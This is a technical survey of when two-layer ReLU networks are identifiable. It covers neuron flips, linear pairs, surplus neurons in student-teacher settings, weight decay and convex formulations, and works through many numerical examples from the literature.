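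Two surplus neurons are enough for a student to match any teacher, whichever of the teacher's neurons it flips. Flipping a set of neurons leaves out a linear function, whose gradient is the sum of their incoming weight vectors, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. One linear pair can supply that function. A teacher with ten neurons has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such sets, so a student with twelve neurons can match it with any combination of orientations.

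With only one surplus neuron, the loose version holds if the true units have different hyperplanes. Each of those hyperplanes needs at least one student neuron, and the single neuron left over cannot form a linear pair somewhere else. The strict version can still fail. The teacher σ(x) + σ(x − 1), which has a single input, equals

2σ(x) − σ(−x) + σ(1 − x) − 1.

At x = 0.5 this is 1 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, and at x = −2 it is 0 − 2 + 3 − 1 = 0, both of which match the teacher's output. Two of the student's three neurons face the opposite way from the teacher's. The neuron −σ(−x) has its kink at the same point as one teacher neuron and supplies the linear function needed to flip the other.

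### Flips without any surplus neurons

Sometimes the missing linear functions cancel among themselves, and then a flip needs no extra neurons. *A Local Convergence Theory for Mildly Over-Parameterized Two-Layer Neural Network* (Zhou, Ge and Jin, 2021) gives such a case for networks without biases. In the paper's student network, each neuron's outgoing weight equals the length of its incoming weight vector, so it is never negative. This rules out linear pairs away from the teacher's creases, because A_H and B_H can add up to zero there only if both are zero, but it does not rule out flips.

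Their counterexample is a teacher whose outgoing weights are all 1 and whose incoming weight vectors add up to zero. Reversing every vector changes the output by the sum of the input sums, which is zero. With the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), this gives

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) = σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂).

At (3, −1) both sides equal 3. The student has the same width as the teacher and zero loss, but none of its neurons points in the same direction as a teacher neuron.

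Zhou and colleagues therefore use the absolute value as their activation function in place of ReLU. The relation between the two explains a good deal about flips:

σ(z) = ½|z| + ½z.

A ReLU neuron's output is the sum of a linear half, w·x/2, and an absolute-value half, |w·x|/2. The absolute-value half contains the crease and is the same for a neuron and its opposite, so only the linear half distinguishes them. But the output layer adds up the linear halves of all the neurons, and each neuron's contribution cannot be recovered from the total. When every input is as likely as its negative, subtracting the best-fitting linear function from the ReLU teacher leaves exactly half the sum of the absolute values |ω_j·x|, which is the same whichever way the true units face.

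Biases and outgoing weights of mixed sign do not prevent flips either. An example by Petzka and colleagues has four neurons, three of which can flip together. In the notation used here, those three satisfy

2σ(x₁ + 1) − σ(2x₁ + x₂) − σ(1 − x₂) = 2σ(−x₁ − 1) − σ(−2x₁ − x₂) − σ(x₂ − 1) + 1.

The three input sums on the left, multiplied by their outgoing weights, add up to 1, so the flip shifts only the output bias. The fourth neuron keeps its orientation. A network can therefore fix the orientation of some of its neurons but not others.

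Ramakrishnan uses a flip to challenge an earlier result. The two networks are

θ₁: σ(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + σ(−x₁ − 1) + σ(−x₂ − 1) − 6

θ₂: σ(−x₁ − x₂ + 2) + σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) − 10

The two networks give the same output at every input, for example −6 at (0, 0), −2 at (3, 3) and −4 at (−3, 0). The three creases enclose a triangle around the origin. Inside it, all three neurons of θ₁ output zero, whereas all three neurons of θ₂ are active and their gradients cancel, so the networks' activations differ there even though their outputs match.

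A lemma by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick lists conditions, mostly on how the creases cross, under which any two networks with the same function should differ only by reordering and positive rescaling. Ramakrishnan argues that θ₁ meets all of these conditions, so θ₂ contradicts the lemma. On this view, the conditions guarantee at most that any *nearby* network with the same function is a rescaling of the original, and Ramakrishnan leaves even this as a conjecture.

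With three neurons, every network that computes this function is a reordering or rescaling of θ₁ or θ₂. A flip at equal width takes the network from one to the other, and the weights cannot be changed gradually to get there without altering the function along the way. The weights of a linear pair, however, can be changed gradually while the function stays the same.

### Four accounts of the same freedom

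Petzka and colleagues turn these observations into a classification by simplifying a network in three steps:

- **R1:** remove the inactive neurons.
- **R2:** merge copies.
- **R3:** rewrite each pair of opposite neurons as one ReLU neuron plus a linear function, add up all the linear functions, and represent the total by a single linear pair.

They hypothesised that R1 and R2 would be enough, as the corresponding steps are for tanh, but the six-neuron zero network is a counterexample. Their first theorem is that if two networks have gone through all three steps and compute the same function, then reordering, positive rescaling and flips turn one into the other. Each flip also adjusts the network's linear part. Their second theorem is that flips are unnecessary if, in each network, all neurons have different hyperplanes and no set of neurons has input sums that add up to a constant when multiplied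 by the outgoing weights.

A network can go through all three steps and still have more neurons than necessary. The three-neuron student above still has three neurons after R3, because its linear pair supplies a function that the flipped unit needs. The pair becomes unnecessary only when that unit is flipped back. A search for redundant neurons that stops at merging and cancelling would therefore overestimate the size of the teacher.

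Ramakrishnan instead subtracts one network from the other and asks when the difference is zero. The method first reduces the difference to a minimal form by dropping inactive neurons, merging copies and rescaling so that every outgoing weight is 1 or −1. For example, two neurons with incoming weights (4, 4, 4) and (1, 1, 1), outgoing weights 2 and 3, and no biases become one neuron with incoming weights (11, 11, 11), since 2 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 11. The main proposition is that the reduced difference computes a linear function plus a constant only if its neurons form linear pairs. Two networks are therefore functionally equivalent exactly when nothing remains of their difference, or when only linear pairs remain and their linear functions sum to zero.

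The proof of the proposition also looks at where the function bends, but along a line through the origin. The proof is incomplete for neurons without biases, because all their creases cross such a line at the origin. Using a line that crosses one crease at a point away from all the others fixes this. The lemma of Petzka and colleagues avoids the problem by working in a small ball around such a point, so the result itself is not in doubt.

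Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, call copies "positive twins" and opposite neurons "negative twins". Positive twins always make a network non-identifiable, even if we consider only nearby weights, because we can shift outgoing weight gradually from one twin to the other. The effect of negative twins depends on their outgoing weights, as two single-input networks illustrate.

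The function x equals σ(x − t) − σ(t − x) + t for every number t. No single ReLU neuron can compute this function, so two is the minimum, but the neurons' shared crease at x = t can be anywhere. If the teacher has t = 0 and the student has t = 7, they compute the same function with the same number of neurons, but neither student neuron is a multiple of a teacher neuron. The loose version can therefore fail at equal width if the teacher contains a linear pair.

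The function |x| = σ(x) + σ(−x) also uses negative twins, but it is identifiable among two-neuron networks. Its kink at zero has strength 2 and its leftover linear function is −x, so a student needs A = 1 and B = 1 at zero. A two-neuron student can achieve this only with one neuron facing each way.

Stock and Gribonval treat flips as a separate problem, since they can occur without any twins. Their example is σ(−x) + σ(x − 1), which equals σ(x) + σ(1 − x) − 1. The graph falls to zero, stays flat from 0 to 1, and then rises. On the flat stretch, both neurons are off in the first network, while in the second both are on and their outputs sum to a constant. For each network, the only nearby parameter settings that give the same function are rescalings.

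Flips also have a name in singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Carroll, in *Singular Learning Theory (SLT)*, introduces a master's thesis from the University of Melbourne that applies the theory to small ReLU networks. Carroll calls a flip an orientation reversal and calls the condition that makes it possible "weight annihilation": multiplied by their outgoing weights, the incoming weight vectors of the flipped neurons add up to zero. One example is

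σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1) + 2 = σ(1 − x) + σ(x + 1).

Between −1 and 1, both sides equal 2, but both neurons are off on the left side and on in the right side. The two configurations compute the same function but need not be equally probable. Carroll reports that Bayesian learning does not favour configurations in which active neurons cancel.

For a student as wide as its teacher, Carroll's classification agrees with the matching condition, provided that the teacher has the fewest possible neurons and no two of them share a hyperplane. For a wider student, Carroll concludes that each surplus neuron is either inactive or shares its crease with a teacher neuron. This is the loose version of the claim, and the three-neuron student above is a counterexample. Carroll compares the places where the two functions bend, assuming that each function bends at the crease of every active neuron. This is true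 of the teacher but not of a student with a linear pair or a cancelling group, because the crease of such a pair or group does not appear in the function.

### Why the exceptions cannot be set aside

All these counterexamples need exact relations between weights, whereas the networks with only the standard symmetries, reordering and positive rescaling, are dense. Ramakrishnan gives explicit conditions that are sufficient for a one-output network to be of this kind:

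- No outgoing weight is zero.
- No two neurons are copies or opposites.
- If each incoming weight vector is first multiplied by its neuron's outgoing weight, then no selection of these vectors, added or subtracted in any combination, gives zero.

The last condition is stricter than necessary. The network σ(x) + σ(x − 1) violates it because 1 − 1 = 0. But a flip requires a sum of zero without subtraction, and the possible sums here are 1, 1 and 2, so this network has only the standard symmetries.

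Randomly chosen weights satisfy these conditions with probability one, but a student with surplus neurons cannot satisfy them if it computes the same function as the teacher. If all m of its neurons were active and on different hyperplanes, its function would bend along m hyperplanes. The teacher has only k < m neurons, so its function bends along at most k. At least one student neuron must therefore be inactive or share its hyperplane with another.

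Stock and Gribonval prove a related result for a teacher with no twins and no set of neurons that can flip together at equal width. Any network that computes the same function and has no inactive neurons or twins must have the same number of neurons as the teacher.

A twelve-neuron network with random weights will almost certainly compute a function with twelve creases, and no smaller network can compute that function. Tiny random changes to the weights of the three-neuron student above will almost certainly stop it from being an exception, but it will also stop matching its one-neuron teacher. Its new function will have three creases, two of them very close together, and will need three neurons.

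Training on the teacher's outputs pushes a wider student toward being an exception, since it can reach zero loss over all inputs only by becoming one. Petzka and colleagues expect exact exceptions to matter little in practice, but note that a network close to one may still show its effects.

### Other activation functions

ReLU is not alone in allowing flips. An activation function φ has the same freedom whenever

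φ(z) − φ(−z) = cz

for some constant c. This is the case for every function that is the sum of a linear function and an even one. The difference removes the even part and doubles the linear part.

Leaky ReLU outputs z for positive z and μz for negative z, usually with a small positive μ. For positive z, the difference between its outputs at z and −z is z − (−μz) = (1 + μ)z, and negative z gives the same formula. Because of this, Petzka and colleagues point out, their two-layer results carry over to leaky ReLU. If μ = −1, the coefficient c = 1 + μ is 0 and leaky ReLU becomes the absolute value, so a flip needs no compensation.

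The smooth relatives of ReLU satisfy the same equation with c = 1:

- GELU is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Since Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1, the difference is zΦ(z) + zΦ(−z) = z.
- SiLU is z·s(z), where s is the sigmoid. The sigmoid also satisfies s(z) + s(−z) = 1, and the same calculation gives z.
- Softplus is ln(1 + eᶻ). The difference is the logarithm of (1 + eᶻ)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This fraction equals eᶻ, so the logarithm is z.

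The table compares these functions with tanh, for which the difference does not grow in proportion to z:

| Activation function | φ(2) | φ(−2) | Difference at z = 2 | Difference at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaky ReLU, μ = 0.1 | 2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| GELU | 1.954 | −0.046 | 2 | 4 |
| SiLU | 1.762 | −0.238 | 2 | 4 |
| Softplus | 2.127 | 0.127 | 2 | 4 |
| tanh | 0.964 | −0.964 | 1.928 | 1.999 |

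The three-neuron construction works for all of them except tanh:

φ(z) = φ(−z) + φ(z + s) − φ(−z − s) − cs.

So two surplus neurons are enough to break both versions of the claim for GELU, SiLU and softplus as well. The ReLU proof that there are no other possibilities does not carry over directly, because it relies on creases, which smooth functions do not have, and on positive rescaling, which these three functions do not allow. Opposite neurons in such a network form a linear pair only if their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights are all exact negatives of each other.

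Squared ReLU does not satisfy the equation, but it satisfies a similar one, σ(z)² + σ(−z)² = z². Flipping a squared-ReLU neuron therefore reverses the sign of its outgoing weight and leaves a quadratic function for the rest of the network to supply. Other pairs of opposite neurons can supply it, because the squares of different weighted sums of the inputs can be linearly dependent, as in (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² = 2x₁² + 2x₂².

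## Conditions that make every extra neuron a copy or inactive

A flipped neuron needs a linear function from the rest of the network, and a linear pair can provide it. The strict version of the claim therefore holds whenever the teacher's weights prevent these linear functions from balancing. In the matching condition, B_H is the total strength of the student's neurons that face away from the chosen side of the hyperplane H, and the vectors B_H w_H must add up to zero. The results below on surplus neurons, positive weights and minimal students are short deductions from this condition, not published theorems.

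### One surplus neuron

If the student has k + 1 neurons and the teacher's k weight vectors ω_1, …, ω_k are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), then every student neuron is either inactive or a copy of a teacher neuron.

As the previous section showed, a student with one surplus neuron has all its active neurons on the true units' hyperplanes, with at most two on any one of them. The balance becomes

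B_1 ω_1 + … + B_k ω_k = 0.

Independence makes every B_j zero. A single neuron facing backwards on a hyperplane would make B_j non-zero. Two such neurons could cancel each other's contributions to B_j, but then no neuron would be left to produce the teacher's crease. So no active neuron faces backwards.

It is not enough that no two weight vectors lie on the same line. In the teacher σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂), the third vector is the sum of the other two, and a student with four neurons can match it:

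σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) + 2σ(x₁ + x₂) − σ(−x₁ − x₂).

Both networks output 5 at (3, −1) and 1 at (1, −4). Three of the student's four neurons face the opposite way from every true unit.

The result needs slightly less than independence. If the true units have different hyperplanes, the strict version fails with one surplus neuron exactly when the vectors α_j ω_j of some group of units add up to a multiple, possibly zero, of another unit's weight vector. The student can then flip the group and place its extra neuron on the other unit's hyperplane to supply the missing linear term.

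The guarantee no longer holds with a second surplus neuron. The three-neuron student in the previous section is a counterexample, because it matches a one-neuron teacher and a single non-zero vector is always linearly independent.

### Positive outgoing weights

If none of the student's outgoing weights is negative, the student's width no longer matters. A_H and B_H then cannot be negative. As in the student network of Zhou and colleagues, this rules out linear pairs away from the teacher's creases, and also cancelling groups. Such a student computes a convex function, so the teacher's outgoing weights must be positive.

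Flips are still possible, but not if all the teacher's weight vectors lie in an open half-space, meaning that some direction v has a positive dot product with each of them. Taking the dot product of the balance with v gives

B_1 (ω_1·v) + … + B_k (ω_k·v) = 0.

No term on the left is negative, so every B_j is zero. The outgoing weights are positive and cannot cancel, so no active neuron points backwards. The strict version therefore holds for a student of any width.

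Linearly independent vectors ω_j always lie in an open half-space, because some v satisfies ω_j·v = 1 for every j. The half-space condition also covers many teachers with more units than inputs. For example, a teacher with two inputs and a hundred units qualifies if every unit has a positive weight on the first input.

The teacher σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1) just misses the condition, since its weights are 1 and −1. The previous section showed that both neurons can flip together. A wider student can also stop halfway:

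½σ(x − 1) + ½σ(1 − x) + ½σ(−x − 1) + ½σ(x + 1) − 1.

At x = 3 this gives 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 2, which is the teacher's output. To restore the guarantee, it is enough to add a second input with a tiny weight on one neuron, so that the vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0.01).

The half-space condition cannot be weakened. By Gordan's theorem, if vectors do not lie in an open half-space, some weighted sum of them is zero, with nonnegative coefficients that are not all zero. If we scale these coefficients down so that none exceeds the corresponding α_j, a student with at most 2k neurons can use them as its B_j.

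### Several outputs

Ramakrishnan also proves that, with several outputs, the matching condition applies to each output separately. The result for one surplus neuron therefore still holds, and the result for positive weights holds if no outgoing weight to any output is negative.

Flips are harder with several outputs, because the network has to compensate for them in every output. With a single output, one linear pair is enough for any set of flips. But if a teacher has the two outputs σ(x₁) and σ(x₂), flipping both neurons leaves the first output missing x₁ and the second missing x₂. A linear pair computes one linear function and sends multiples of it to the outputs, so it cannot supply both, and the student needs two pairs, or four surplus neurons. One pair can still compensate for flipping one of the two neurons, so two surplus neurons are enough for a student to have extra neurons that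 are neither copies nor inactive.

### What weight decay removes

Networks trained in practice usually have outgoing weights of both signs, but weight decay has a similar effect to a ban on negative ones. Weight decay adds to the loss a constant λ times half the sum of the squared weights. Before multiplying by λ, a neuron with outgoing weight a and incoming weights w contributes ½(a² + ‖w‖²), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Positive rescaling changes this number without changing the function. *On Learnability via Gradient Method for Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Akiyama and Suzuki, 2021) points out that the smallest value it can reach is |a|·‖w‖, when |a| = ‖w‖. For the neuron 6σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3), the contribution is ½(36 + 5) = 20.5 as written, and it falls to 6√5 ≈ 13.4 when rescaling makes |a| and ‖w‖ both about 3.66.

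After this rescaling, weight decay ranks students that match the teacher exactly by the sum of |a_i|·‖w_i‖. (This assumes that biases carry no penalty. If the hidden neurons' biases do, the length of (w_i, b_i) replaces ‖w_i‖ and the argument is the same.)

The student's neurons on a hyperplane H together add at least (|A_H| + |B_H|)·‖w_H‖ to the penalty, with equality only if neurons facing the same way have outgoing weights of the same sign. In turn, |A_H| + |B_H| is at least |A_H + B_H|, which is |α_j| on a true unit's hyperplane and zero elsewhere. So every exact student has a penalty of at least |α_1|·‖ω_1‖ + … + |α_k|·‖ω_k‖, which is the teacher's penalty when its units have different hyperplanes. A student that reaches this minimum has no cancelling groups, no linear pairs off the teacher's hyperplanes, and no copies of opposing sign. Its inactive neurons have all their weights at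 zero, since nonzero weights would add to the penalty without improving the fit.

The following students all compute 6σ(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3):

| Student | Cost after rescaling |
|---|---|
| The original neuron | 6√5 ≈ 13.4 |
| Two copies, outgoing weights 4 and 2 | 6√5 ≈ 13.4 |
| The original plus the cancelling pair ±5σ(x₁ − x₂ + 1) | 6√5 + 10√2 ≈ 27.6 |
| Two copies, outgoing weights 10 and −4 | 14√5 ≈ 31.3 |
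| The opposite neuron plus a linear pair | 18√5 ≈ 40.2 |

Some flips survive. Flipping a neuron doesn't change the length of its weight vector, so a flip is free if it needs no linear pair. On the hyperplane of true unit j, the backward-facing neurons of a cheapest student can carry any share t_j of the outgoing weight α_j, from 0 to 1, provided that

t_1 α_1 ω_1 + … + t_k α_k ω_k = 0.

If the weighted directions α_j ω_j lie in an open half-space, every share is zero and the strict version holds for every student that minimises the objective. Otherwise, a wide enough student can flip some units, at least partly, without increasing the objective.

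These free flips are less fragile than flips at equal width. The teacher σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + σ(−x₁ − x₂) flips completely without extra neurons, but raising its last outgoing weight to 1.1 prevents this. With one more neuron, the student can flip most of the third unit and keep the remainder:

σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) + 1.1σ(−x₁ − x₂) = σ(−x₁) + σ(−x₂) + σ(x₁ + x₂) + 0.1σ(−x₁ − x₂).

At (−2, −5), both sides equal 7.7 and have a cost of 2 + 1.1√2. The three weighted directions surround the origin and still do after any small change to the weights.

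The chance that the true units' weighted directions all lie in some half-space depends on the number of units compared with the number of inputs. If the directions are independent and uniformly random, Wendel's formula gives this chance. With 10 inputs, it is 1 for up to 10 units, ½ for 20 units, and about 1 in 1,900 for 40. So for a teacher with many more units than inputs and no particular structure, weight decay alone will rarely determine which way every neuron faces.

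### What weight decay leaves undecided

Weight decay also does not determine how many copies a true unit has. To split a neuron in the proportions p and 1 − p, multiply all its weights and its bias by √p for one copy and by √(1 − p) for the other. The copies contribute the fractions p and 1 − p of the original output, because each contribution is a product of an outgoing and an incoming weight. Their penalties are the same fractions of the original penalty. For the neuron 5σ(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5), which already has |a| = ‖w‖ = 5, this gives:

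| Neuron | Outgoing weight | Incoming weights | Bias | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | (3, 4) | −5 | 25 |
| p = 0.5, each copy | 3.54 | (2.12, 2.83) | −3.54 | 12.5 |
| p = 0.9, larger copy | 4.74 | (2.85, 3.79) | −4.74 | 22.5 |
| p = 0.9, smaller copy | 1.58 | (0.95, 1.26) | −1.58 | 2.5 |

The total is 25 in every case, and it stays at 25 if either copy splits again. So weight decay removes the false units, those on hyperplanes where the teacher has no crease, but its penalty is the same whether the network has one copy of a true unit or a hundred.

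All of this applies to students that match the teacher exactly, but a student trained with a positive weight penalty does not. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2020) gives an example with one neuron, one input x = 1 and one target y = 1. The objective is (1 − aσ(w))² + ½(a² + w²). Its minimum is at a = w = 1/√2, where the network outputs ½ instead of 1. If the penalty is multiplied by a small λ, the optimal output is 1 − λ/2, which approaches the target only as λ goes to zero.

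The argument about cheapest students therefore describes the limit of a vanishing penalty. Let R be the teacher's cost. The teacher has zero loss, so its objective is λR, and the best student's objective cannot be higher. Its cost is therefore at most R and its loss at most λR. As λ goes to zero the loss vanishes, and any network that the students approach is an exact student of cost at most R, which makes it a cheapest one. (The weights have to stay bounded for this, as they do if the penalty covers the hidden biases.)

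### Recovering a teacher from samples

Akiyama and Suzuki prove a version of this result for a finite number of samples. Their teacher has m units with positive outgoing weights, orthogonal weight vectors and no biases, and the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere. By the half-space argument, such a teacher allows no free flips. The student minimises the squared error plus λ times the sum of |a_i|·‖w_i‖. If λ is small enough and the number of samples exceeds some polynomial in m, the input dimension and log(1/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the neurons of the optimal student point in exactly m different directions. The squared errors in these directions and in the units' total strengths, each summed over the units, are at most of order mλ².

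For a fixed positive λ, the student's neurons are copies of one another but only approximate copies of the true units. The theorem also counts directions rather than neurons, so it allows any number of copies.

The proof compares two effects of strengthening a neuron in the direction θ. The squared error falls at a rate given by the correlation between the student's current errors and σ(θ·x), while the penalty rises at the rate λ. At the optimum, the correlation can't exceed λ in any direction, and neurons can point only in directions where it equals λ. Akiyama and Suzuki show that for small λ there are m such directions, one close to each true unit.

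By a second theorem, gradient descent converges to the optimum if each neuron's step size depends on the size of its weights and the student is wide enough. The required width grows like exp(1/α²), where α sets the step size and has to be smaller than λ²/8 if the objective stays below 1. For λ = 0.1, this makes 1/α² larger than 640,000, so the required width is enormous. Akiyama and Suzuki leave open whether fewer neurons would be enough, but their experiments suggest they would. In one experiment, a student with 15 neurons learned a teacher with two. The student neurons that started near a teacher neuron's direction moved towards one of the teacher neurons, and those that started far from both shrank to zero. In another, with five teacher neurons and 100 samples, a student with 100 neurons estimated the function well, whereas students with five and ten neurons overfitted.

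Li, Wang and Ding (2023), in *Provable Identifiability of Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks via LASSO Regularization*, study a different penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the incoming weights, with the outgoing weights fixed at 1 or −1. In linear regression this penalty is called LASSO, and it sets many coefficients to zero. The teacher has r neurons with biases. Its p inputs are standard Gaussian, and it uses only a few of them. Among all students with mean squared error at most σ², where σ is the noise level, the one with the smallest penalty recovers the teacher's weights and biases up to reordering, with an error proportional to σ. The required number of samples grows with p only as log⁴(p/δ), although the detailed bound also contains the factor r¹³.

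This is a strong result about sparse teachers, but the student has as many neurons as the teacher, so none are surplus. Li and colleagues note that the theory does not address wide networks. Even in a wider student, the penalty would not determine the number of copies, because with outgoing weights fixed at 1, splitting w into αw and (1 − α)w leaves the total penalty unchanged.

The theorem's assumptions also seem too weak to exclude flips, which leave this penalty unchanged. They require the cosine of the angle between any two weight vectors to be at most 1/r^ω in absolute value, for some constant ω > 0. Three neurons with unit weight vectors at 120 degrees to one another, outgoing weights of 1 and no biases meet this condition when ω = 0.6, because the cosines are −0.5 and the bound is about 0.52. But the three vectors add up to zero, so reversing all of them gives a student with the same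 function and the same penalty, and no reordering turns one network into the other. Requiring ω to be at least 1 would exclude flips, because the weight vectors would then be linearly independent.

### Describing every optimal network

Work begun by Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen in 2020 describes all the optimal networks for a given data set and a positive penalty, without assuming a teacher. It starts from the fact that, for all neurons active at the same data points, the outputs on the data are a linear function of the incoming weights.

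If two neurons share a pattern and their outgoing weights have the same sign, one neuron can replace them without changing the outputs on the data, provided its combined vector |a|w equals |a_1|w_1 + |a_2|w_2. Each neuron's penalty is the length of its combined vector, so the replacement has a smaller penalty than the original pair unless their vectors point in the same direction. Two such neurons in an optimal network must therefore be copies of each other. This leaves one unknown vector for each pattern and sign, and finding the best vectors is a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global one. The problem can still be very large. For 100 data points with three coordinates, the bound that Wang and colleagues quote allows about 4.3 million patterns, although 101 neurons are always enough for an optimal network.

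Wang and colleagues prove that once a network is wide enough to reach the lowest possible objective, every optimal network can be obtained from a solution of the convex problem by reordering and splitting neurons, with the same square-root scaling as above. They also prove that neurons with the same pattern and sign are copies at every stationary point of the training objective, including every local minimum. This second result therefore holds even if training reaches a stationary point that is not optimal.

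Their example has three data points, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with targets 1, 0 and 0, and a penalty constant of 0.1. The convex problem has a unique solution, in which only one vector, (0.86, −0.79), is non-zero. Every optimal network, however wide, therefore consists of one neuron split in arbitrary proportions. Wang and colleagues trained a five-neuron network twice by gradient descent, and both runs ended in such a split, up to numerical error.

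*Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) describes the case in which the convex problem has many solutions. All optimal networks give the same outputs on the training data. Each combination of pattern and sign allows its neurons only one direction, and solutions differ only in the strengths of these directions. Mishkin and Pilanci call an optimal network "p-unique" if every other optimal network can be obtained from it by reordering and splitting neurons, and they prove that this holds when the convex problem has a unique solution. A sufficient condition is that all the neurons that could be active have linearly independent outputs on the training data.

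Mishkin and Pilanci remove the copies with a separate pruning procedure. If the neurons' output vectors on the training data are linearly dependent, the procedure rescales the neurons, keeping their total output fixed, until one reaches zero. It repeats this until the remaining vectors are linearly independent. In the 0.9 and 0.1 split above, it can delete the smaller copy and enlarge the larger one to make up for the lost tenth of the unit's output.

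They also consider choosing among optimal networks by the sum of the fourth powers of the neurons' weight lengths, since the sum of squares is the same for all of them. This works only among networks with no copies left to merge. For 5σ(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5), splitting the neuron evenly in two lowers the sum of fourth powers from 1,250 to 625, so minimising that sum alone would lead to more and more copies.

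*Exploring the loss landscape of regularized neural networks via convex duality* (2024) identifies critical widths at which the connectivity of the set of optimal networks changes, and extends part of the analysis to networks with several outputs. In the earlier example of a two-neuron teacher and a three-neuron student, the solutions for the smooth activation function without weight decay formed a ring of twelve lines and planes. For ReLU with a vanishing weight decay penalty, the ring consists of six arcs that meet at six points. At each point one neuron has all its weights at zero, so its input weights can no longer vary freely as they could without the penalty. Along each arc, that neuron grows as a copy of one true unit while another copy of the same unit shrinks.

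*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) derives formulas for the optimal sets with and without weight decay when the input is a single number and the neurons have no biases, so their dimension, boundedness and connectivity can be compared directly. Suppose m neurons with positive incoming weights must together produce a slope s > 0. Without a penalty, the only condition is a_1 w_1 + … + a_m w_m = s, which describes an unbounded set of dimension 2m − 1. With a penalty, a_i = w_i for every neuron and the squares of the w_i add up to a fixed number slightly below s. These solutions form a piece of a sphere, with dimension m − 1. For three neurons, the penalty reduces the dimension from five to two, and the remaining two dimensions describe how the slope is divided among the neurons.

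If the convex problem has several solutions, the optimal networks can differ by much more than splits. Mishkin and Pilanci searched the optimal sets for ten small classification data sets and compared the test accuracy of the networks they found. The best and worst networks differed by 5 percentage points on one data set and by 20 or more on four. On horse-colic, accuracy ranged from 59% to 85%. One of their search methods used the test data to choose a network, so the highest accuracies are not evidence of what training could achieve, but the differences show that networks with the same training outputs and the same penalty can give very different outputs on new inputs.

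## Fitting data is weaker than matching the function

The conditions so far assume that the student agrees with the teacher at every input. Training only compares the two at the data points, so a student with zero training loss can differ from the teacher elsewhere. The proof that a student reproduces every crease of its teacher relies on comparing gradients on the two sides of a crease, inside a small ball that no other crease intersects. To repeat this proof with data, we need data points close to the crease on both sides.

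### One true unit, two neurons that are not copies

Suppose the inputs are whole numbers and the teacher is σ(x − 1.5). Consider the student

0.5σ(x − 1) + 0.5σ(x − 2).

Both networks output zero up to x = 1. From x = 2 onwards, the student outputs 0.5(x − 1) + 0.5(x − 2) = x − 1.5, the same as the teacher. The two functions therefore agree at every integer and everywhere outside the interval from 1 to 2. Inside that interval, they differ most at x = 1.5, by 0.25.

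The two student neurons have creases at 1 and 2, so neither is a copy or an opposite of the true unit. Creases at 1.25 and 1.75 would fit the data equally well. A one-neuron student must have its crease at 1.5, because the data fix both straight pieces of its graph and they meet there.

The previous section showed that weight decay removes neurons on false creases from students that match the teacher exactly. Here it does not remove them if the biases are unpenalised. The penalty, the sum of |a_i|·|w_i|, is 1 for the teacher and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the student, and no other network that fits these data has a smaller one. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) quotes a formula for the lowest penalty with which a network with one input and unpenalised biases can represent a function. It is the larger of the total change in the function's slope and the absolute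 value of the sum of its slopes at the far left and far right. The slope has to rise from 0 to 1, so both numbers are 1 however many creases the rise is split across.

Including the biases in the penalty breaks the tie. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2023) shows that a crease at position p that changes the slope by s then adds |s|√(1 + p²) to the penalty. The total is √3.25 ≈ 1.803 for the teacher and 0.5√2 + 0.5√5 ≈ 1.825 for the student. The graph of √(1 + p²) curves upwards, so one crease always has a smaller penalty than two on either side of it. If the network also has a free linear term, the function that fits the data with the smallest penalty is unique, and under some conditions on the data no other fit has fewer creases. The preference can be very weak, however, since moving the data and the teacher 100 units to the right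 reduces the difference in penalty from 0.022 to about 0.0000001.

Drabik, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification*, find the same contrast when the network only has to separate two classes, giving each data point an output with the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. Their data have one input and at least three label switches. With penalised biases, the minimal-norm function is unique and has exactly one crease in each block of equal labels except the first and last, which have none. With free biases, there are generally infinitely many minimal-norm functions. If the network instead minimises the logistic loss, a standard classification loss, plus a small weight penalty with free biases, all the creases in a block must lie between the same two neighbouring data points, which still leaves the freedom seen in the integer example.

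With several inputs the freedom is narrower. By the merging argument of the previous section, if two neurons of a minimum-norm network are active at the same data points and their outgoing weights have the same sign, their incoming weights must point in the same direction. If the biases are not penalised, the neurons' creases can therefore differ only by a parallel shift that crosses no data point. Such shifts have little effect when the data are dense. If the points in the one-input example were δ apart, the creases would be at most δ apart and the functions would differ by at most δ/4, so the student's neurons would be approximate copies of the true unit.

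### Neurons that are active at every data point

There is more freedom if a crease misses the data altogether. A neuron that is off at every data point can have any weights that keep it off. A neuron that is on at every data point is linear there, so r such neurons together contribute

(a_1 w_1 + … + a_r w_r)·x + (a_1 b_1 + … + a_r b_r).

Only this total affects the fit. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1,

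σ(x₁ + 1) + σ(x₂ + 1) = σ(2x₁ + x₂ + 1) + σ(1 − x₁),

because both sides equal x₁ + x₂ + 2. None of the neurons on the right is a copy or an opposite of one on the left.

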